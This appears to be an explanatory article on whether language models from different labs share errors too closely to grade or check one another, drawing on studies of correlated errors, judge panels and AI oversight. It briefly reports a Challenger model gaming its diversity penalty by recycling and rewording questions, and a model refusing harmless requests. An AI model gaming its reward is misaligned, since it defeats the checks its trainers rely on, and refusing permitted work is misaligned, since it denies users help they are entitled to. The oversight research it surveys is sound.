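# Are AI models from different labs too alike to check one another?

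## What did Sutskever say, and how could shared data make models alike?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A handful of companies build the strongest ones, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. People often use one company's model to grade another's answers, review its code, or vote alongside it on a panel. These checks are most useful when the two models make different mistakes. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said that different companies' models come out of the first stage of training nearly the same because the companies train them on the same data.

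In that first stage, called pretraining, the developer gathers a very large amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, though it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

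In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model or, in mathematics and programming, software that checks the result. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the labs' published reports in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* and found that pretraining draws on public web text, while post-training typically relies on each company's own data and methods.

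### The exchange with Patel

The remark came near the end of a podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), released on 25 November 2025. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had been asking about AI systems that do AI research. In some forecasts, a million copies of Sutskever run on a server, all coming up with ideas, and Patel asked how much the copies would add. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same".

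Patel then asked why models from entirely different companies, whose datasets might not even overlap, are so similar. Sutskever answered that the datasets may overlap more than it seems. Patel said that human research teams probably have more diversity than teams of AIs would, and that raising the temperature (the setting that makes a model pick less probable words more often) just produces gibberish. He asked how to get AI agents with different prejudices and ideas, as scientists have. Sutskever attributed the lack of diversity to pretraining, saying that pretrained models are "pretty much the same" because the data are the same. He said differences start to emerge in RL and post-training because different people come up with different RL training.

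Both men were talking about diversity of ideas among AI researchers. The worry that one lab's model will miss another's errors comes from other work. When Sutskever brought up AI judges a minute later, he was discussing competition between agents and did not address whether a judge might share the blind spots of the model it grades. He gave no measurements and qualified his claim with "I believe." His claim is about pretrained models, but nearly all the products people use have also gone through post-training. Even if he is right about pretrained models, the finished models could still differ a good deal.

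Earlier in the interview, Sutskever had explained that pretraining leaves little room for choice because a company needs all the data. In RL, a company has to choose among hugely varied training tasks. But he suspected that researchers take inspiration for those tasks from the public evaluations on which they want a new model to look good. If that is common, the labs' RL choices also have a shared source, and post-training may make the models less different than his later answer implies.

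### Why the same text would give the same model

The reasoning behind "same data, same model" is short enough to write down. Take some context, such as the first half of a sentence. Let *p* be the distribution of next tokens in the corpus after that context, and *q* the distribution that the model predicts. Pretraining minimises the average of −log *q* over the tokens that really occur, and that average splits into two parts:

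```
average loss = H(p) + KL(p || q)
```

The first term, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the model. The second measures how far the model's predictions are from the corpus; it is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Training therefore pushes every model towards *p*, whatever its architecture, and two models that both reached *p* would make the same predictions. Real models don't reach it because their size and data are finite, and their predictions can differ from *p* in different ways, especially on contexts that the corpus hardly covers.

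Training on the same data may or may not lead two models to make the same errors. Sutskever wondered whether a model's mistakes might fall where the pretraining data happen to give little support. Two models with the same gap in their data would both be guessing, and might guess differently. But if the data contain a popular misconception, both models learn it as the likely continuation, and the second model will tend to approve the first one's mistake.

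Two labs' corpora can make their models alike without being identical. Suppose each lab takes 90% of its text from one public pool and 10% from private sources. The share of any kind of text can then differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two corpora. This limit applies only to the overall mix, so the two models may still have very little in common on a subject that only one lab's private data cover.

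It is harder to say how large the public pool is in practice. Vu and colleagues list the sources that developers of older models named, which often include Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), Wikipedia, code from GitHub and collections of books. Versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi, from four companies, all learned from parts of Common Crawl. The companies later stopped giving details about their sources.

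| Model family | An earlier disclosure | The latest one that Vu and colleagues record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3: Common Crawl, WebText2, two book collections, Wikipedia | GPT-4: nothing |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 1: Common Crawl, C4, scientific preprints, books, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange | Llama 4: public data, licensed data and data from Meta's own products |
| Phi (Microsoft) | Phi-2: code, Stack Overflow, synthetic "textbook" text, filtered Common Crawl | Phi-3: public web data and synthetic text |

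As of May 2025, Vu and colleagues had found no specific account of training data in the reports on models released after 2023. They suspect copyright lawsuits are the reason. The published record therefore supports Sutskever's premise for models up to about 2023. For later models, the premise rests on inference. Developers reuse old data and add new web text, so the overlap has probably persisted. The Llama 4 entry is slight evidence against this, because a rival cannot simply download everything people write inside Meta's products. Sutskever presumably knows more than the public about what large labs train on, but he gave no details either.

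### Distillation

Models can also grow alike without sharing a corpus, if one learns from another. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a teacher model, collects the answers and trains a student model on them. In the formula above, the teacher's distribution replaces the corpus, so the student becomes more like the teacher, including in its mistakes. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models that learned from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It also points out that a student trained this way will not surpass the best existing models.

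In these cases the copying happens in post-training, the stage where Sutskever says models begin to differ. A lab could collect its own corpus, then distil from a competitor's model and lose some of the difference that corpus had produced.

The United States and China are in a diplomatic dispute over how common this is between rivals. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict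 its use for building competitors. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the accusation is right, a Chinese model is a less independent check on an American one than the separation between the companies suggests. How much less would depend on how much of the Chinese model's training came from the American model's answers, and neither side has given a figure.

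### AI-written text and model collapse

The web now contains a lot of text that models wrote, and developers collect it when they next scrape the web for training data. Researchers have mostly studied this as model collapse, which *Future of AI Models* (2025) defines as a gradual loss of diversity and meaning over successive generations, as each model's output enters the training data of the next.

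A small example shows the mechanism. Take a corpus of 100 documents and ten rare facts, each of which appears in just one document.

1. A model trains on the corpus and learns, perfectly, to mention each fact in 1% of what it writes.
2. The model writes 100 new documents. For any one fact, the chance that none of the 100 mentions it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%.
3. The next model trains only on the new documents. If a fact is missing from them, its probability is now zero, and no later model in the line can bring it back.
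4. Repeat. After two generations the chance that a given fact has gone is 53%, and after five it is about 73%.

So on average, between two and three of the ten facts survive, and those appear more often than they used to. Random sampling caused all the loss in this example, starting with rare material, even though every model learned its data well.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the effect well known in 2024 by training each version of a model only on the output of the version before it. Over the generations, such models forget the rare parts of the original data and eventually stop producing meaningful text. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because few developers would throw away all their human-written text, and Vu and colleagues treat the case as an impractical extreme. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse does not happen if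 developers keep the original data and add the new text to it. In the example, the documents that mention the ten facts then stay in the pool, so no fact can disappear from it.

Suppose a model estimates a single quantity, and each batch of generated text adds a random error with variance σ². If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance after *n* generations is *n*σ², which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the *n*-th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the pool, so its error is weighted by 1/*n*. The total variance is then σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), which never exceeds (π²/6)σ², or about 1.64σ². Vu and colleagues cite a claim in later work that this limit holds for all models.

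Estimates of how much AI text a scrape contains are unreliable. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate, from before May 2025, of up to 40% for popular sites such as Quora. That figure covers only popular sites, so it isn't an estimate for the web as a whole.

Collapse also happens within a single line of models, and does not by itself make different labs' models alike. If two labs run the example above separately from the same starting corpus, each line will have lost about seven of the ten facts after five generations. Chance decides which facts each line loses, so the two drift apart, and the probability that both still contain a given fact is only about 7%. They can grow alike only if they learn from a common pool of data.

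Vu and colleagues tested the common pool with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta. They trained each copy on a different speciality: science exam questions, school mathematics word problems, or grade-school science. Then, in each of 15 rounds, all three models wrote text into one pool and trained on a mixture of that pool and older data. Without the pool, a model did clearly worse on another's speciality than the specialist did, with a loss of around 3 compared with around 2. When half of the training data came from the pool, the weaker model's loss also fell to around 2. The models became more alike because each learned the others' specialities. In a simplified mathematical version, a small or moderate share of pooled text improved every model, and it helped more when the private datasets differed more.

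Models with equal loss can still give different answers, though, and the experiment did not check whether the three models had begun to make the same mistakes. Its new data were also purely synthetic, whereas a real web scrape would include human writing.

Models also lose variety at different speeds. *Break Step* (2026) put eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters through the same loop. The model continues 4,200 prompts, a filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on those. Minitron-4B, Granite-3.3-2B and two StableLM models lost variety of vocabulary fastest, three models from the Qwen and SmolLM families lost it more slowly, and SmolLM2-1.7B lost it slowest of all. Even at this size, the starting models differed enough to affect how fast they lost variety.

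### Competition and self-play as sources of variety

If pretraining makes models alike, their differences must come from later stages, and competition between labs might produce some of them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) presents a theoretical model of developers competing for places on public rankings. When developers turn effort into capability in similar ways, competition can lead to a monoculture, where all the models have much the same strengths and weaknesses. The models diverge when each developer has a comparative advantage. Both effects seem to occur in practice, since developers improve most where they lag, but differences between categories of task persist. Sutskever also predicted specialisation, with future AI companies settling into niches such as litigation or some complicated area of business.

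Patel next asked why nobody had publicly proposed a version of self-play that works for language models. In self-play, copies or versions of a model compete and learn from the outcome. Sutskever replied that it had interested him because it creates models from computing power alone, which matters a great deal if data are the bottleneck. He called the older form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow" because it was good only for negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategy. He thought self-play was now used in a different form, and named debate, prover–verifier set-ups (one model has to convince another that its answer is right) and AI judges with an incentive to find mistakes. He added that competition in general makes agents try to be different. An agent that can see how others approach a problem has a reason to choose a different approach, so something like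 this, he said, "could also create an incentive for a diversity of approaches".

Patel's premise was already out of date. *SPIRAL* (2025), which appeared five months before the interview, trained language models by self-play on two-player zero-sum games, and the gains carried over to reasoning more broadly. This is evidence against the claim that self-play is "too narrow", at least for skills. The early evidence on whether self-play makes models more varied is discouraging.

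Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system in which one model both writes and solves programming problems, with none written by humans. They gave the trained models and the original base models *k* attempts at each test problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. The self-play models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and moved slightly ahead, though that lead was not statistically significant. So self-play had mostly made good answers more frequent, without adding solutions that the base model could never reach. The spread of probabilities over possible next words also narrowed during training. The tests covered just two models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters. If the pattern holds for larger models, self-play after pretraining needs no new data but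 stays within the range of solutions the base model could already reach, so two labs that start from nearly the same base model would be choosing from nearly the same solutions.

Language itself may be part of the problem. The rules of a game limit what players can do and determine who won. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) hypothesizes that self-play loses variety in language because questions in ordinary words offer no comparable check. But agents can also end up alike in games. In a simple task from *PopGen* (2026), two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Five runs each produced four agents from different random starting points, with no reward for being different. The four agents collectively used all four landmarks in only one run, and in another they all settled on the western one.

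*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when training does reward variety. It builds on R-Zero, a system in which a Challenger model writes questions and a Solver model answers them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's most common answer makes up half of its attempts, and it is penalised for questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch. The Challenger avoided this penalty by recycling questions from earlier rounds and by writing questions that looked new but needed the same reasoning, such as a puzzle about chickens and rabbits that returned as one about cars and wheels. *R-Diverse* therefore translates each question into a short program that captures its solution, and penalises similarity between those programs across all rounds. R-Zero typically stalled or declined after three rounds, while the new version kept improving for five.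 With a 4-billion-parameter base model, its average on seven mathematics benchmarks reached 52.6, against 49.1 for R-Zero and 42.6 for the untrained base. The method adds variety only to the questions, which all train a single Solver.

Subramaniam and colleagues came closer to what Patel was asking for, a group of agents that think differently. They had several copies of one model debate problems and settled each answer by majority vote. Then they trained each copy separately. Copies that wrote first drafts were trained on their own drafts that agreed with the vote, and copies that acted as critics were trained on their own records of correcting an answer or keeping a right one. Over five rounds on competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with Microsoft's Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral. A single model trained the same way peaked after one round and then got worse,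 as its answers narrowed to a small range. In the group, one measure of diversity held steady and another increased, as the critics' answers became less and less predictable to one another. The method requires training and running several models instead of one. Separate training data was enough to make the copies diverge, even though they began identical and were not rewarded for being different. This fits Sutskever's account of why models that share their data come out alike.

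## How alike are models from different labs?

Sutskever offered no measurements, but other researchers have measured how alike models are in several ways, and their results depend a good deal on what they measured. Two models can pick the same wrong answer on an exam but write in styles that a program easily tells apart and disagree about whether to help with a questionable request. When one model checks another, shared errors matter most.

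### Wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Helm. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. This same-wrong-answer rate leaves out questions both got right, since any two good models agree on those.

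| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average same-wrong-answer rate | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Rate if models picked wrong options at random | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Increase if both models have the same developer | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 0.076 | no data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 |

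The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most questions there have ten options, while Helm's have four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates what each feature adds when the others stay the same. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than sharing a developer. The regression estimate is about 0.74 for two accurate models from different companies and about 0.62 for two average models from one company. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, since the best models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

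A few pairs of models are close to identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. For comparison, a Llama vision model and the Llama text model it was built on gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

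Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one of them is a common misconception. Any model that gets the question wrong picks the misconception 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two models that err independently will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 0.54, compared with 0.33 if they chose at random. Much of the 0.60 on Helm could therefore come from how people write exam questions.

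Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline on a more recent set of 38 models, which includes GPT-5.6. They put questions from ten benchmarks to each model five times. For each of the 703 pairs, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong, and computed the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then compared this share with an expected value:

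```
expected = h × p1·p2 / (p1 + p2 − p1·p2)
excess   = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
```

Here *p1* and *p2* are the two models' error rates, and *h* is the probability that two wrong answers from the other 36 models to the same question are the same. A tempting wrong option raises *h* and therefore the expected value. If both models are wrong 40% of the time and *h* is 0.5, the expected value is 0.125. An observed share of 0.25 would then give an excess of 0.14, about the average Tieman and Markou found.

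That average is still hard to interpret, because the formula doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose all models always answer the same half of the questions correctly, and each independently misses each remaining question 80% of the time. Their error rates are again 40%, but all the errors fall in the harder half, and the excess is 0.24 even though the models have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate failing on the same question from choosing the same wrong answer.

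The differences between pairs are more informative. Tieman and Markou compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, separately and in pairs. Two texts share patterns if they take up much less space compressed together than apart. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. The association held on all ten benchmarks after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22). Ordinary text can therefore help identify the more independent pairs, although nobody has yet shown that panels chosen this way make fewer mistakes.

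When one model grades another, a wrong answer they share raises the score, whatever the reason they share it. If a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model it grades answers 60, both might be wrong on 15 and give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The judge would mark those 9 as correct, along with the 55 that both got right, and give the model 64 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues tested this on the leaderboard data, using each judge's own answers as the key. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate ones, because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

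### Answers to open-ended prompts

Shared errors and homogeneity are fairly separate. In Tieman and Markou's data, the excess was 0.141 for the model pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. Homogeneity matters more for Patel's question of whether a million AI researchers would have different ideas.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 responses per model to each. An embedding model converted each response into a list of numbers, which were compared using cosine similarity. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with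 our" in a description of phone cases. Two models from the same lab, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen, produced the same motto word for word.

In the best-known example, a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses of 25 models formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the experiment with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on twelve topics, and reanalysed responses that Jiang's team had shared with them. The two clusters had appeared in a two-dimensional plot. In the new data, such plots captured only 25–41% of the variation, and three clustering methods all found more than two groups. A language model then labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and a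 weaver in 13.6% (some responses offered several metaphors). In the shared responses from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. On this prompt, the models therefore look more alike than Jiang and colleagues had described, with one dominant metaphor instead of two. Responses about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of responses to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11, so a score of 0.8 looked very high. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72,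 and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs did, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

However, that 61% comes from pairs of answers by the same model. The averages between models range from 0.71, roughly the level of answers with different ideas, to 0.82, about 0.1 above that level. The evidence that one model repeats itself is therefore better than the evidence that models from different labs have the same ideas. Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording. They now describe two prominent regions in the picture and call the unrelated prompts a reference for scale only.

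Neither team measured how varied people's answers are. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and a crowd of people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid participants, but dropped it because they suspected most submissions came from language models.

They also tested whether a different prompt would increase variety. The strongest of five rewordings told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this prompt, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120 across all 15 models. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeller could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so some of the added variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

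### Inside the models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained on text and models trained on pictures have something in common, and grow more alike as they improve. Shared data alone should not produce this similarity. The paper proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. This is a rival to Sutskever's explanation, since models from different labs could be alike because they describe the same world.

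The comparison works on representations, the patterns of numbers that stand for inputs inside a model:

1. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record the representation of each item.
3. For every item, list its ten nearest neighbours in each model.
4. Count how many of the ten appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all items.

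Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, so the two lists had fewer than two neighbours in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a strong match with some noise or a poor match. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled one another more.

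They suggest several reasons. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are better at finding the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. A common kind of training makes the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* approach, up to a constant,

```
log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]
```

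where *P(a, b)* is the probability that the two occur close together. This compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. If every event produced exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and neither lost any information, the probabilities would be the same for images and for text. Both models would then learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so real models can only approach this. As one would expect, longer and more detailed captions raised the scores.

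Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can inflate measured similarity. Some common measures give higher scores, even to unrelated models, when each representation contains more numbers. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which gives them more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, the team repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images, recomputed the scores, and used the results to set a new zero point. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. The team calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports much the same from 204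 pairs of models, whose agreement fell as the test required closer matches in the degree of similarity.

Even agreement on neighbours is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the test set from 1,024 items to a million, and the tendency of better language models to match vision models more closely became much weaker. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of the small set but the closest 0.001% of the large one, so the larger test is much stricter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the overlap stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test set. In *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), captions that were wrong only in fine details scored about as high as the right ones, which also suggests that the agreement is coarse. The errors a checker needs to catch are often in such details.

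Researchers also dispute what the convergence means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the alignment is spurious correlation, which would not show that models have recovered the structure of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that alignment scores depend on the test data as well as the models, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

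The hypothesis also doesn't explain why models would make the same mistakes, since coming closer to reality should only make them agree more on right answers. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this overlap, and shared misconceptions in the training data are an obvious candidate for the rest.

### Values, style and conduct

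The strongest evidence of difference comes from questions about values. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower price on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit. Judge models scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).

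At least two of the twelve models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Only one of the 66 possible pairs of models had to differ for a request to count, so these totals don't show how often a typical pair disagrees. The team also designed the requests to be difficult, took the list of values from conversations with Claude, and mostly used Claude models as judges. Still, some patterns differed by company. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's put more on efficiency. On the requests that divided the models most, Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others. Models from the same company sometimes disagreed too.

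Models from different labs also differed when judging whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A second lab's model can therefore give a second opinion on ambiguous rules, though the disagreement doesn't show which judge is right.

Models from different labs write in recognisably different styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five models wrote a text, using 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of each text were shuffled, so much of the difference is in vocabulary. It fell to 58.1% when another model first summarised each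 text in a paragraph, which suggests that the content differs too, but less. However, a classifier needs only a small, consistent difference, and two models with different favourite phrases can still make the same mistakes. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the other four models and tested it on Grok's texts, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

Some models also behave unlike the rest. Zhang and colleagues counted the answers in which one model's score differed markedly from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 had the most such answers, and was more willing to meet requests that other models treated as harmful, such as writing dark stand-up comedy about suicide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second because it sometimes refused harmless requests. Later Claude models did this much less, so a difference in behavior may be specific to one model rather than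 common to all of its developer's models.

Models are much more alike in their everyday manner. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) repeatedly asked nine models to choose one of two personality traits and adopt it in their response without naming it. A judge model then inferred the choice from the response. They used thousands of these choices to rank 144 traits for each model. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. All nine favoured traits such as "systematic" and "analytical" and avoided "foolish" and "sycophantic". They differed most on traits in the middle of the ranking, such as "poetic" and "playful". This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results, because models can share a default manner and still respond differently when a request forces a choice between two values.

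### Is shared data the cause?

Few experiments vary only the training data. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) describes one in which researchers trained a tiny version of GPT-2 separately on web text, subtitles, news, and a mixture of Wikipedia and books. The choice of corpus affected how the models learned grammar more than their random starting values did, but its effect shrank as training went on. The researchers concluded that training data "only very partially explains" the similarity between models. One would most expect this result for grammar, though, because subtitles and news reports follow nearly the same English grammar while containing very different facts and misconceptions.

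The most direct evidence on later training comes from Sun and colleagues, who fine-tuned base models (models with pretraining only) from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling two such models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same prompts, and the classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In style, at least, the fine-tuning data mattered far more than the base model. One would expect distillation to make a lab's model resemble the model it learns from in the same way.

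The same classifier gives a rough test of what Sutskever said about pretraining. Given a text from one of four open models, it identified which model wrote it 96.3% of the time for the post-trained versions and 87.3% of the time for the base versions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For Llama and Qwen alone, accuracy was 97.8% after post-training and 81.7% before. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of texts were written in response to different kinds of prompt, but it fits his view that models differ more after post-training. It also shows that "pretty much the same" was too strong for these base models.

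Post-training can make models more alike too. In Krishna and colleagues' rankings, GPT-5.1 correlated more closely with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.91) than with OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o (0.83), even though it probably shares a base model with GPT-4o. Shared pretraining data cannot explain that difference. Krishna and colleagues list similar corpora, overlapping pools of human annotators and similar safety requirements as causes of the shared personality.

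Nobody in these studies pretrained large models on separate corpora and then counted the wrong answers they shared. Until someone does, we can only infer how much of the agreement Kim and colleagues measured comes from shared data.

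## How well do models from different labs catch one another's errors?

Suppose a model gets 10% of items wrong, and so does the model that checks it. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1% of items. Correlated errors add to that. For two models with the same error rate *e* and an error correlation of ρ,

```
P(both wrong) = e² + ρ · e(1 − e)
```

If two models each get 10% of answers wrong and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, both will be wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, of answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the first model gets 100 wrong. The correlated checker would also be wrong on 46 of those, compared with 10 for an independent checker. Some of the 46 may still be caught if the checker works out its own answer and gets a different wrong one, since the disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong. A checker that only passes or fails the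 work provides no second answer to compare.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Correlation limits panels in the same way. If *k* judges make errors with a mean correlation of φ, averaging their verdicts reduces the random variation less than averaging *k* independent verdicts would. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would reduce it equally:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)
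```

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can raise that to at most 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Kohli (2026) measured these values in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli repeated the measurement on three other tests.

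| Test | Choices | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 3 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 3 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 2 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel of nine AI judges never meaningfully beat its best member. When all nine agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and 0.44 between judges from the same family, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors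 more alike.

On the first three tests, "error" means disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the nine models may share a reasonable reading that 45 of the 100 people also chose. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench doesn't use these annotators.

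The human annotators were not independent by this measure either, as ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Kohli drew those labels at random from each item's pool, so they are correlated only because some items divide people more than others. This must also account for some of the correlation between the models' errors. To estimate how much, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that divided people to a similar degree. The mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of the models' correlation, though an item can be hard for models without dividing people.

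### Do judges favour models like themselves?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity for multiple-choice questions. It asks how often two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, and compares this with the agreement one would expect from their accuracy alone:

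```
observed   = average over questions of Σ p1(option) · p2(option)
expected   = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) × average of 1/(options − 1)
similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
```

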